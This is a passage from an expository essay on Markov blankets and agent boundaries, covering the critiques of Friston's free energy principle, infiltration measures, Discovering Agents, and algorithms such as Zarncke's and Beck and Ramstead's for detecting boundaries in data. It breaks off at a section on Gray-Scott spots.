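Even after choosing the system, a modeller must decide how much detail to include. Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with the knee-jerk reflex. In their graph, a doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain both act on the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. If the modeller takes the brain's command as the internal state, its blanket includes the spinal neurons, which are its child, and the hammer, which is the child's other parent. Under the rules of Friston's 2013 paper, the hammer is then a sensory state of the patient. If she instead takes the spinal neurons as the internal state, the blanket includes the leg's movement and anything else that might move the leg, such as a kick from a third person. She could leave out these other parents, but the remaining variables would no longer guarantee independence.

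Critch's one-step condition works better for the hammer. The hammer stays in the external state, because predicting the next step doesn't require conditioning on an effect's other causes. If the spinal neurons are the active state and nothing lies between them and the hammer, the blow counts as infiltration, since the external state directly sets the patient's action. The modeller can remove this infiltration by adding the tendon's stretch as a sensory state.

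Bruineberg and colleagues anticipate the objection that their graph is too coarse, and reply that there is no natural point at which to stop refining it. The hammer acts on the tendon, the tendon on the muscle, and the muscle on a nerve. They quote the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson, who argues that there is always a cause closer to the brain, down to the ions at the last gate. If the sensory state is supposed to be the most immediate outside cause of what happens inside, the boundary moves further inwards as the model gets more detailed.

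The same thing happens in a thermostat. A probe's reading may pass along a wire, through an amplifier and into a register before it reaches the logic, with each stage copying the one before. The engineer can choose any of these stages as the sensory state, with the earlier stages outside the boundary and the later ones inside. The infiltration is zero whichever stage is chosen. The retreat therefore shows that independence alone can't select one of these boundaries, though it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

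The available data also limit the choice. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that nobody can model the firing of single neurons from a brain scan that averages over many thousands of them. Statisticians usually compare models by how well and how simply they explain the data, so new data can favour a new graph with new blankets. Spector and Graham (2022), in a commentary published with the article, object that the free energy principle does not identify the large-scale or small-scale variables needed to understand the brain.

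In a 2021 passage quoted by Bruineberg and colleagues, Friston and his co-authors admit that any coupled system has "a vast number" of possible partitions, and that starting from different internal states produces a different one. In practice, a researcher who wants the partition that follows a cell's membrane, rather than one that cuts the cell into five arbitrary pieces, has to supply that preference herself.

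### A glider in an empty world

The choice of world distribution can make results misleading even when the variables are sensible. In 2024, the AI alignment writer Dalcy gave an example from Lenia, a continuous version of Conway's Game of Life in which each cell of a grid repeatedly adjusts its value according to the cells around it. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid and keep their shape. Dalcy suggests that a robust glider seems to have a boundary because we can imagine bullets and other hazards hitting it and the pattern mostly surviving. But infiltration is an average over the world distribution, so it reflects these encounters only if the distribution includes them.

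The simplest distribution Dalcy considers contains only a glider with a random starting point and direction. Under this distribution, even an absurd division can have zero infiltration and exfiltration, although every square acts directly on its neighbours. Dalcy calls this "accidental boundary-ness". For example, the grid could be coloured like a chessboard, with the black squares as the inside and the white squares as the outside. The glider covers many squares of both colours, so its position and direction can be worked out from the black squares alone. Because Lenia is deterministic, the black squares also determine everything that happens next, and the white squares can't improve the prediction. The same holds with the colours exchanged.

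The conditional independence was accidental, and it fails once a few bullets are added. Suppose that, in one step out of ten, a bullet one square wide sits on a white square and disturbs the neighboring black squares, and that its presence could not be inferred from the black squares beforehand. Seeing the white squares as well then reduces an observer's uncertainty about the black ones by at least 0.47 bits per step.

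Less extreme changes to the distribution also affect the measured infiltration. In the coin system with the side channel at q = 0.1, infiltration is 0.052 bits per step if the coin is fair, 0.032 bits if it lands heads 90% of the time, and 0.007 bits if it lands heads 99% of the time, even though the side channel is equally open in all three cases. Similarly, an engineer who logs a building only during a week of steady weather may conclude that it is well sealed only because the weather varied too little to reveal leaks.

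Adding bullets doesn't single out the glider, however. In Lenia, one cell can affect another only within a fixed distance per step. We can surround any patch of the grid with two frames, each at least as wide as this distance, and call the inner frame the active state and the outer frame the sensory state. Nothing beyond the frames can reach the patch or the inner frame in one step, and nothing in the patch can reach the outer frame or anything beyond it. Infiltration and exfiltration are therefore zero under every world distribution, even if the patch is blank. To prefer the glider to a framed piece of empty grid, we need something like Critch's further requirement that the system's decisions keep the arrangement in existence. Whether a glider meets this requirement depends on the hazards it faces, and therefore on the choice of distribution.

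Dalcy leaves open whether there is one true distribution for the physical world on which all observers would agree. Lenia has no such distribution, because its rule doesn't specify the starting conditions. Dalcy would give little weight to starting conditions arranged so precisely that everything later decays into noise, but admits that this judgement feels subjective.

One way to avoid judging how the outside is likely to behave is to take the largest infiltration that any outside behaviour could produce. In the coin system with q = 0.1, the maximum is 0.055 bits per step, which an experimenter reaches by controlling the coin herself and making it disagree with the probe about 37% of the time. This number depends only on the wiring. Information theorists call this kind of maximum a channel capacity, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, list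 a causal version of it among the suggested measures of an agent's influence. The disadvantage is that the maximum may depend on situations that never occur. For example, a lock that opens only to one particular million-digit code has the same capacity to let a message in as a lock whose code is written on the door, even though the first is much less likely to be opened.

### Intervening on the mechanisms

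Dalcy's own remedy is to derive the distribution from stable mechanisms in the world. If a Lenia world contains a gun that fires in random directions and a few scattered sources of food, the distribution should give weight to histories with bullets and food shortages, but not to a history in which everything dissolves into noise, because no mechanism in that world produces it. Dalcy therefore proposes to start from a causal model of the mechanisms and test a boundary by intervening, which means changing one part of the model and seeing what else changes. On the chessboard, changing one white square is enough, because the black squares beside it change at the next step.

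The method Dalcy has in mind comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would charge different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

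Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time if it chooses right and 30% of the time if it chooses left.

An ordinary causal graph for this world has three variables: the choice, the position and whether the mouse gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism variable" for each, which specifies how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the one for the position is the iciness of the floor, and the one for the cheese is the probability that it is on the right. An experimenter can change each mechanism while holding the others fixed. If she puts the cheese on the right only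 10% of the time and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials, the mouse starts going left, so she draws an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule. If she makes the floor icy enough that the mouse slips 75% of the time, it also switches sides, so she draws an arrow from the iciness to the decision rule.

These arrows differ because the mouse cares about the cheese for its own sake, but cares about the ice only because the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, a shorter 2022 account by the same researchers, describes an experiment that distinguishes the two arrows. When the experimenter cuts the link between position and cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, and the arrow from the iciness disappears. An arrow that would survive such a cut is "terminal". A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow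 enters its mechanism, and a goal if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. The experimenter can therefore discover which variables are the decision and the goal without assuming either in advance.

Whether a system can adapt to an intervention depends on when the intervention happens. Moving the cheese in every trial changes the mechanism, and the mouse can adapt. Moving it once, after the mouse has finished learning, changes only the outcome of that trial, and a mouse that learns only from earlier trials can't respond. Kenton and colleagues use this distinction to classify a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. They say the same about most policies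 trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A trained policy with fixed settings generally doesn't adapt when the effects of its actions change, but the training process would have produced a different policy.

This result separates two ideas that Critch combines, being an agent and having an information boundary. The thermostat on the wall can have a perfect information boundary without being an agent. The larger system that does count as an agent includes designers, drawings and a factory, and nobody would expect it to have a tidy boundary. MacDermott and colleagues also separate the two ideas. They describe agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how quickly and how well a system adapts, how much influence it has, and how coherently it pursues a goal over time. Separation from the environment, in the sense of a Markov blanket, is another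 dimension on their list, with a cell wall, skin and the encryption of a company's internal emails as examples.

*Discovering Agents* identifies decisions and goals, not the line between inside and outside, so it doesn't give Dalcy a ready-made test for boundaries. Dalcy suspects that informational and causal separation will each need their own measure. That seems right, because with the two memory cells, every informational measure gives the same result for a good division and a bad one.

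Interventions also don't remove the need to choose variables. Kenton and colleagues assume that the experimenter knows how to measure and set every variable, including the mechanisms. She can easily do this for the position of a piece of cheese, but the internal state of the glider is harder because she first has to decide which cells belong to the glider. MacDermott and colleagues accept that agency is relative to a "frame", meaning the variables in the model. In their example, Mr Jones decides whether to water his grass. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk around his garden.

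Interventions do help with the choice of distribution. An experimenter who flips a white square learns that the division is bad even if bullets almost never occur. She still has to decide which interventions are worth testing, but she doesn't need to know how often those changes would happen without her.

### A modeller's tool or a border in the world

If every blanket depends on somebody's choice of variables and distribution, it is doubtful that a blanket can be part of the world. Bruineberg and colleagues compare blankets to the markings on a map. Mountains and rivers on a map stand for features of the landscape, but contour lines don't, though they are useful. A Pearl blanket is a useful part of a model, like a contour line, while a Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, as a river is.

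They point out that several papers blur the two by stating that a Markov blanket "induces" the independence of internal and external states. But this independence is part of the definition of a blanket, so the blanket can't cause it. A physical membrane can cause it by blocking molecules, but whether it does is a biological question.

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish three ways to defend the stronger claim. A literalist holds that the world really is a network of nested blankets, which is a metaphysical assumption that the mathematics can't establish. An instrumentalist holds only that it is useful to model the world this way, which is harmless but doesn't settle where a mind or an organism ends. A realist takes the middle position that blankets in a good model represent real borders. She needs a reason to prefer one model to the others, and once she has it, the blanket may contribute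 little.

Some realists reply that the real borders are those of systems that minimise free energy. Bruineberg and colleagues answer that this condition excludes too little. Researchers have used the same theory to describe the Earth's climate, chemical reactions between enzymes, and the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If all of these qualify, minimising free energy can't be what distinguishes living or thinking things.

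In *The Markov Blanket Trick*, Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) make a similar complaint about the principle as a whole. They argue that it merely uses the Markov blanket formalism to extend Bayesian inference to every domain, which they call the trick. The trick is easy to apply to a stone. The temperature inside follows the air temperature, and heat has to pass through the surface. If we treat the surface as the blanket, we can describe the temperature inside as the stone's estimate of the temperature outside. This description isn't false, but we learn nothing about stones from it. Raja and colleagues also argue that active inference, the theory of perception and action built on the principle, presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them.

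*One person's modus ponens* (2022), a published reply, accepts that the argument it responds to is valid but rejects one of its premises, and holds that later work on the free energy principle can answer the issues raised. The stone example suggests that much depends on what the principle is used for. A description that fits everything can still be a useful common language, as it is in much of physics, but it can't also serve as a test of which things are alive or which boundaries matter.

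*The emperor has no blanket!* (2022), a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, argues that their critique doesn't go far enough, because Friston blankets don't do what their proponents expect even if we accept them as a theoretical construct. Another commentary argues that there aren't two types of blanket. It holds that blankets have different meanings because they belong to different models, and that in suitable models a blanket can be interpreted as a surface in space.

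Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the distinction but think it is too sharp, and prefer a continuum from instrumental to ontological readings. The engineer's log can illustrate a case in between. Suppose she finds a boundary in one winter's data and uses it to predict what will happen when a technician cuts a certain wire. If this and later predictions succeed, she has better reason to think the boundary is real than if it had only summarised the log. Bruineberg and colleagues acknowledge that scientists use Bayesian networks to plan interventions on physical systems, treating the model as a map of how the parts influence each other. Success with interventions is evidence that a contour-line reading is too weak, though it doesn't make a boundary independent of the model.

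Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues respond to all 35 commentaries in *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022). They return to whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets and what Friston blankets can explain. They end by criticizing the indiscriminate use of both Markov blankets and the free energy principle.

One commentator rejects the assumption, behind much of the dispute, that a good theory would find a single boundary. This commentator argues that no general theory of agency should be expected to find one, and that relying on auxiliary assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to suspect instrumentalism. The philosopher Andy Clark had reached a similar view in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017), a reply to Jakob Hohwy, who holds that the blanket marks a principled line between the mind and the hidden causes outside it. Clark argues that the Markov property does not pick out a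 unique or fixed boundary in biological agents. He welcomes this because he thinks that a mind can extend into the body and its tools, and that its limits can change over time.

A system can have many boundaries without difficulty if each is used to answer a different question. An engineer worried about tampering can draw the thermostat's boundary at its memory, and one studying heating bills can draw it at the walls of the house. But a system with thousands of Markov blankets loses some of them all the time and continues to exist. This is hard to reconcile with the claim, which Bruineberg and colleagues quote from Allen and Friston, that a system's existence depends on conserving its Markov blanket.

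Even when parties assign the same probabilities to events, the choice of variables complicates Critch's hope that very different parties could agree to respect boundaries. If one AI system draws a person's boundary at the skin and another includes the notebook where she keeps her plans, they can use the same formula and still disagree about whether altering the notebook violates her boundary.

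## Finding a boundary in data

The engineer with the unlabelled log must propose a boundary before she can measure the leakage across it. Several algorithms search for boundaries in recorded data, and they differ in how much she has to supply. One starts from a split of the columns into two parts and finds only the sensor and the action. Another groups the columns without an initial split. A third also allows a column to move from the inside to the outside during the recording.

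### Sensors and actions from a given split

Causal blankets require the most to be known in advance. Rosas and colleagues assume that the log is already divided into two processes, X and Y, and that there is a reliable model of each one's next value given the past of both. The method then groups the possible pasts of Y in the way that Biehl and Polani group present states. Two pasts belong to the same group if they give the same probabilities for X's next value, whatever the past of X. If X is the system and Y its surroundings, the group containing Y's actual past is the sensory state. Grouping the pasts of X by what they predict about Y gives the active state in the same way.

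Suppose the log contains only a room's temperature, recorded as cold or warm, and the position of a heater switch. The switch is on after two cold readings in a row and otherwise off, apart from occasional random failures. The temperature history could be thousands of readings long, but all possible histories fall into two groups, those that end with two cold readings and those that don't. The sensory state is therefore a single bit, which isn't recorded in any column of the log.

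Every split has a causal blanket because the sorting can always be done. In the worst case, no two pasts lead to the same predictions, so each forms its own group and the blanket is a complete record of both histories. The grouping is also the smallest summary that preserves the predictions, because combining pasts from different groups would lose the difference between their predictions. Rosas and colleagues prove that the blanket is unique, apart from the names of the groups, and that it retains all the transfer entropy in both directions.

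Since a blanket always exists, finding one says nothing in favour of the split. Rosas and colleagues therefore compare splits by the dependence that the blanket leaves over. This is the shared-noise term again, except that it conditions on the whole past of both processes instead of the present state:

E[ξ] = I(X′;Y′|past)

The smaller it is, the better the split.

Suppose four columns of data come from draught sensors, two in one room and two in another. At each step, a draught passes through each room with probability one half, independently of the other room, and both sensors in the room register it. Splitting the sensors by room leaves 0 bits of mutual information between the two groups. Separating one sensor from the other three leaves 1 bit, and pairing each sensor with one from the other room leaves 2 bits. The split by room correctly ranks first.

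The ranking fails when each column has its own independent noise. The coin system's four variables (coin, probe, memory and action) can be split into two groups in seven ways. Given the present state, the variables' next values are independent of each other, so E[ξ] is zero for all seven splits, including the one that groups the coin with the memory and the probe with the action. E[ξ] is also zero for every split in any deterministic world, because the past leaves no uncertainty for the two sides to share. A small E[ξ] may therefore not be evidence for a split, although a large one is still a reason to reject it.

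The method also needs a lot of data. If each side is a single binary column and the engineer considers only its last ten values, each side has 1,024 possible pasts. Together they make over a million combinations, and she needs an estimate for each one that can occur. Rosas and colleagues also warn that when the log leaves out part of the system, the groups only summarise predictions and don't show what would happen under an intervention. In the heater example, a real thermostat that waits for two cold readings has to store the earlier one. Because the log doesn't include that memory, the method puts the earlier reading into the sensory state, so something that happens inside the device appears to belong to its surroundings.

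### Clustering first and testing afterwards

In December 2025, the AI alignment researcher Gunnar Zarncke published a program called Unsupervised Agent Discovery, which doesn't need a split. Its input is a table of columns without labels, a starting number of clusters and a tolerance, ε, for the remaining dependence. It works in five steps:

1. It filters out the columns that show too little activity.
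2. It calculates the mutual information between columns and sorts them into clusters, joining the most closely related first.
3. It tests whether each cluster has a boundary, up to a leak of ε.
4. If the test fails, it reduces the number of clusters and returns to the second step.
5. It labels the columns of each cluster as sensory, active or internal, and treats everything else as external.

The test asks whether the next internal state and the next external state are independent, given the system's present state:

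I(V′;E′|V,P,A) = 0

This test resembles the one-step condition, but it doesn't detect exfiltration, because it conditions on V. If the coin system has no side channel but an outside logbook copies its memory directly at every step, the exfiltration is 1 bit per step. But an observer who knows V also knows the logbook's next entry, so the entry adds no information about V′, and the test gives exactly zero.

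The test can miss infiltration. If no noise affects both sides at once, V′ and E′ can be dependent only through E, so the result can't be larger than the infiltration. It is smaller when E′ no longer contains the information that leaked in. The test also leaves out A′, so it can miss an outside influence that sets the system's action directly.

| Change to the sealed coin system | Leak per step | Result of the test |
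|---|---|---|
| The memory copies the coin directly, and nothing outside records the toss | 1 bit of infiltration | 0 bits |
| The memory copies the coin directly, and an outside record keeps the toss for one more step | 1 bit of infiltration | 1 bit |
| The coin sets the action directly, and an outside record keeps the toss for one more step | 1 bit of infiltration | 0 bits |
| An outside logbook copies the memory directly | 1 bit of exfiltration | 0 bits |
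| A random voltage spike reaches the memory and an outside clock in the same step | 1 bit of shared noise | 1 bit |

Adding infiltration and exfiltration to the test would close these gaps, and both use only columns that the program already has.

Zarncke tried the program on a simulation of several simple controllers in a shared environment, and reports three kinds of failure. The first is that agents that share resources or otherwise interact soon end up in a single cluster. The criterion doesn't require this merger, though Zarncke finds it reasonable because such agents aren't strictly independent. Two people in conversation affect each other only through their senses and actions, so each can have a perfect boundary while they exchange a great deal of information. The merger more likely comes from the search procedure, which clusters columns by how much they have in common, and the columns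 for two people in conversation have much in common. Each failed test then makes the clusters larger, until at the limit a single cluster contains everything and passes because nothing is left outside it.

The clustering also treats agents that behave identically as one agent. Zarncke's example is a set of separate solar panels that all respond to the sun in the same way. Here, too, a boundary around a single panel would satisfy the criterion if the panel's next state depends only on its present state and its own sensor reading. But the clustering never produces that boundary as a candidate because it has already joined the panels.

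Better clustering alone cannot separate exact copies. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, points out that no measure of the contents of two exact copies can tell them apart, since each determines the other completely. The copies can still differ causally. Shading one panel, for example, lowers that panel's output but not the others'. Doubrovinski uses this kind of difference to define separation in cellular automata. A region is separated from a later one if, for at least three quarters of all possible changes to the earlier region's contents, the later region carries almost no information about the change. By this definition, under one simple rule on a square grid, a square pattern of side q splits into four separated individuals by step q.

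The third kind of failure occurs with columns that rarely change, because the program needs many samples to label them correctly. Zarncke rewrote the simulated agents so that rare changes didn't occur, so the successful runs come from agents that suited the method. A house thermostat's target temperature might change twice a year. It would be constant in a one-month log, and the filter in the first step would probably discard it, even though it is the column that most affects what the thermostat does.

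Clustering by pairs can also miss relationships among three or more variables. A lamp that lights when two fair coins match shares no information with either coin alone, so comparing columns two at a time gives no evidence that the lamp belongs with the coins. Zarncke describes the work as a precise way to talk about agents and doesn't claim that it can find them in real data yet.

### Labels that change over time

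Both methods assign each column to one side for the whole recording, so the boundary can't follow a moving wave, flame or animal. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) lets the assignment change at every step. The measured elements, such as points along a fuse, stay where they are while the labels "inside", "boundary" and "outside" move across them.

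The input is a set of measurements of every element at every moment, along with a few settings, such as the number of objects to look for. In the model, a small number of hidden, large-scale variables drive all the measurements. For one object, there is one variable each for the outside, the boundary and the inside. In the version that Beck and Ramstead tested, the next values of these three variables are a linear function of their present values, plus noise. Fixing the coefficients that link inside and outside at zero rules out any direct influence between them.

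Each element's label determines which hidden variable drives its measurements. For example, measurements at a point on a fuse follow the inside variable while the point is labelled "inside", and the boundary variable once its label changes to "boundary". An element moving between inside and outside, in either direction, must first become part of the boundary. Elements with the same label may also play different "roles", so burnt and unburnt fuse can both count as outside although their temperatures and fuel levels differ.

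The algorithm starts with a guess, then alternates between estimating the labels with the hidden variables held fixed and estimating the hidden variables with the labels held fixed. After repeating this, it updates the coefficients. Its score, a lower bound on the log-probability of the data under the model, penalises unnecessary complexity. Different starting guesses can lead to different answers, so Beck and Ramstead ran each experiment at least ten times and kept the run with the best score.

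Beck and Ramstead tested the method on four systems. One was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end sends another out at the other. An older, static method based on forces always puts the object around the middle ball, however the cradle moves. The dynamic method most often labels the moving balls as the object, whichever side they are on, and the resting balls as the outside. Balls become part of the boundary only briefly, at impact. The second most common result treats the resting balls as the boundary, the balls that swing on one side as the object, and those that swing on the other side as its environment. Beck and Ramstead say that people see the cradle in both ways, either as a single pendulum or as two interacting groups.

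For the burning fuse, the algorithm received 200 simulated flames, each with temperature, fuel and oxidiser recorded at 200 points and 800 moments. In the best-scoring solutions, the flame is the object, the front and back edges of the reaction zone are its boundary, and the burnt and unburnt fuse are outside. When a flame goes out, the object disappears from the labels too. Some runs instead labelled the burnt section behind the flame as the object, but they scored worse. Friston had used a candle flame as his example of something without a Markov blanket, so the best-scoring solutions are a counterexample, at least if a blanket can move. The hidden variables are harder to interpret than the labels. The inside variable follows the heat the flame releases, and the outside variable gives the flame's position.

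The Lorenz attractor is a set of three equations whose solution circles one centre and then unpredictably switches to another. Its only element is a point with three coordinates. The algorithm labels this point as the object when it circles on the left, as the outside when it circles on the right, and as the boundary when it is in between. These labels mark phases of behaviour, and nothing in the system encloses anything else.

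In the last test, particles that attract and repel each other formed a cell-like cluster with a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects, and the algorithm found five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It kept relabelling eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane. The algorithm counts each stage as a new object because it defines an object's type by how its boundary behaves, and that behaviour changed. A biologist might instead say that the cell had one membrane, which developed, and one nucleus, which contracted.

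These results show that a statistical boundary can move through matter. They are weaker evidence that the algorithm finds boundaries that already existed. The model assumes that inside and outside do not influence each other directly, so the algorithm returns labels for any data, even data from a system without a boundary, as the Lorenz attractor suggests. The engineer could check a proposed boundary by measuring the leakage across it, but in the cradle's most common solution, no ball belongs to the boundary most of the time. At those moments the boundary exists only as a hidden variable in the model, so she has no physical quantity to condition on. The model also does not divide the boundary into sensory and active states.

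Beck and Ramstead accept that Markov blankets are too common to identify an object on their own. They choose the blanket whose labels give the simplest description of the whole system, and say that the labels carry no "metaphysical significance". This reasonably answers the complaint that the formalism doesn't determine a partition, but it makes the choice depend on what counts as simple for the model in use. A linear model will yield different objects from one that allows richer dynamics. Beck and Ramstead also say that their version can't be relied on for prediction, because it treats nonlinear effects as noise and, without new data, its labels soon become equally likely everywhere.

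### Scores that do not start from a blanket

Other researchers look for things that hold together over time and let the boundary follow from that. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) define an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. They want the definition to cover ant colonies, microbial mats and cultures, which have no membrane, and to allow individuals inside other individuals.

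Let S be the state of the candidate system and E the state of everything else, including any sensor that isn't in S. The information that both together provide about the system's next state divides in two ways:

I(S′;S,E) = I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S)

I(S′;S,E) = I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E)

I(S′;S) measures how well the system's current state predicts its next state, and I(S′;E|S) measures its departure from informational closure. I(S′;S|E) measures self-prediction for an observer who already knows the environment. The two measures of self-prediction can differ greatly. For example, if S and E are independent fair coin flips and S′ records whether they match, I(S′;S) is 0 bits and I(S′;S|E) is 1 bit. The published paper distinguishes organismal, colonial and driven individuals by how much they depend on their environment in this sense.

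*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), an earlier preprint of the same work, uses these measures to search for a boundary. The engineer starts with a few columns and adds others one at a time. If adding a column raises self-prediction and reduces the departure from closure, that column probably belongs to the individual. She stops when adding columns no longer helps.

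The stopping rule has a problem because, by the preprint's own algebra, both measures of self-prediction can only rise or stay constant as the system grows. Suppose a memory bit has a 10% chance of flipping at each step, so its current value gives 0.53 bits of information about its next value. A light in another building flips with the same probability, independently of the bit. Adding the light doubles the self-prediction to 1.06 bits and leaves the system informationally closed, so the search keeps it. Adding a second bit that always equals the first, however, changes nothing, so the search leaves it out. Unlike Zarncke's program, which joins things that merely behave alike, Krakauer's procedure can therefore join unrelated things.

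Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, correct for the growth by dividing the score by the size of the group. Under this rule, the memory and the unconnected light together score no better than either alone. They scored 10,000 combinations of species for every group size in a simulated ecosystem, where the success of each species depends on which others are present. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species, and groups of five or six scored highest. When mutations became so frequent that stable communities barely formed, single species scored highest. At still higher rates, the scores fell to zero. This is evidence that groups can predict their own future better than their members can, but the average for a group size doesn't show which species belong together.

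Self-prediction and a good boundary are also different properties. In the coin system without a side channel, the memory leaks nothing, but it predicts 0 bits of its own future on its own because its next value is always a new reading from the probe. A bit that never changes or responds to anything can have the maximum self-prediction score. A search for individuals in Krakauer's sense would therefore favour the unchanging bit over the memory, although a system that responds accurately to its surroundings is closer to what most people mean by an agent.

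In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2017) looks for spatiotemporal patterns rather than a fixed set of variables, because no fixed set can follow a moving glider. A pattern specifies particular values for chosen variables at chosen times, such as "these five cells are black at step 10 and those five at step 11".

A pattern x counts as an entity if every part of it makes the rest more probable. To test this, we divide x into parts and compare the probability of the whole with the product of the probabilities of the parts:

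log₂ [ p(x) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …) ]

Biehl calls this the pattern's specific local integration for that division. The smallest value over all possible divisions is the pattern's complete local integration, and the pattern is an entity if that value is positive.

In the thermostat example, if the room is cold half the time, the probe copies the room correctly 90% of the time, and the memory cell copies the probe correctly 90% of the time, the pattern "room cold, probe cold, cell cold" has probability 0.405. Its weakest divisions separate the room or the cell from the other two. Each gives log₂(0.405/0.225) = 0.85 bits, which is positive, so the pattern is an entity. If the probe errs, so that the room is cold but the probe and the cell both show "warm", separating the room gives −2.3 bits, and the three together are not an entity. The probe and the cell still form an entity by themselves,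 with 0.85 bits.

The extent of an entity can therefore change with what happens, which is what Biehl wanted for gliders. But this is a drawback for finding a boundary, because the thermostat forms one entity with the room as long as it senses correctly and separates only when it makes a mistake. Accurate perception makes inside and outside more probable together, and the measure can't distinguish that from being parts of the same thing. Biehl acknowledges that soap bubbles also meet the definition, and treats being an entity as only one requirement for being an agent. The thesis's definitions of perception and action, like those of Biehl and Polani, apply to whatever entities someone has already chosen.

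### A boundary that is stronger in some places

The tests described so far accept or reject a boundary at some tolerance. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) instead assigns each point x in a region of space a density ρ(x) between 0 and 1, which measures how independent internal and external states are given a local blanket around that point. A density of 1 means complete conditional independence, and lower values mean that more information gets past the blanket. A cell membrane with a few open channels would have a high density over most of its surface and a low density at the channels.

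A map of this kind could help the engineer find the leaks in a boundary. It doesn't show her where the system is, because someone must first choose the inside, boundary and outside for each point on the map. The numbers also depend on the observer's scale, as Possati says.

Possati draws a stronger conclusion about the free energy principle. He argues that where the density is 1, inside and outside have no inferential coupling, so an agent can't learn anything about its surroundings there and should move towards regions of lower density. He seems to confuse conditional independence with independence. The density would be 1 for the thermostat's memory cell, which still shares 0.32 bits of information with the room, received through the probe. A system with a perfect boundary can therefore hold a lot of information about its surroundings.

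### The number of candidates

There are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide a log with n columns into a system and an environment, as *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out in a discussion of Krakauer's proposal. For 30 columns this is over a billion, and for 100 it is about 10³⁰. There are about 10¹⁸ ways to label each of 30 columns as internal, sensory, active or external. Beck and Ramstead note that even finding static Markov blankets is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in all cases, and that allowing labels to change over time makes the search harder.

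Biehl's measure takes even more computation. Four binary variables over five time steps make 20 variables. Each can be absent from a pattern or take one of two values, which gives about 3.5 billion patterns. To score a pattern that includes all 20, a computer would have to compare about 52 trillion ways of dividing it. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* therefore identifies the entities in only two very simple systems. The search is deliberately exhaustive because the definition isn't supposed to rely on anyone's prior idea of what the entities are.

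Practical methods avoid the full search by considering very few candidates. A clustering program that joins 30 columns step by step can produce at most 59 clusters, counting the single columns and the complete set. If the right group isn't among them, no leakage test will find it. *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft that reports no experiments, proposes first reducing the number of variables, by choosing the level of detail at which causes and effects are most tightly linked, and then looking for weakly connected clusters.

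Testing more candidates also produces more false positives. Because the log is finite, a leaky division can pass the test by luck. Suppose the chance of this is one in 10,000. Among a billion leaky divisions, about 100,000 would pass. A boundary that the engineer proposed beforehand and then tested is therefore much better supported than the best of a billion candidates, even if both show the same leakage. She can reduce the problem by searching one part of the log and testing the result on another.

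Zarncke answers the worry about the amount of computation by arguing that people find agents in complicated scenes all the time, so a specialised algorithm should be able to do it. People's success shows that the task is possible, but they don't start from an unlabelled table. They know what animals and machines look like, and they can poke something to see whether it moves.

### Causes that the log leaves out

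A search can also fail because the relevant variable isn't in the log. Suppose two thermostats in separate flats each record the day's weather correctly 90% of the time, and the weather is randomly cold or warm. The log contains both memories but not the weather or the probes. The memories agree on 82% of days and share 0.32 bits of information that nothing else in the log explains. If the tolerance is below 0.32 bits, Zarncke's test rejects the boundary between the flats, and his program merges the two devices into one agent.

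If the log had included what each probe measured, conditioning on those measurements would have removed the dependence. An unrecorded common cause is therefore harmless as long as its influence enters through recorded sensors. Zarncke is most concerned about agents built on language models, which may run on several computers at once and depend on human operators who don't appear in the data. When the log isn't enough, an experiment can help. If the engineer warms one probe with a hairdryer and only one memory changes, she has good reason to treat the flats as separate systems.

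A missing column can also hide a leak. Suppose an outside bit enters the memory directly, but the memory stores only whether that bit matches a random key. Both the bit and the key are fresh fair coin flips at each step. The engineer measures 1 bit of infiltration if the log includes the key as part of the internal state, but none if the key is missing, because the memory's next value then looks like noise. Without the key, setting the outside bit herself doesn't reveal the leak either, because the memory is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 whichever value she sends.

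## A test on self-replicating chemical spots

A simulation can record every variable, and some simulated objects have clearly visible boundaries. John Pearson's preprint *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (2026) tests the same-time condition on such objects, chemical spots that grow, divide, compete and die. The spots affect each other only through reaction and diffusion between neighbouring points. If short-range forces were enough to produce a Markov blanket, as Friston first argued, these spots should have one.

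### Spots that grow, divide and die

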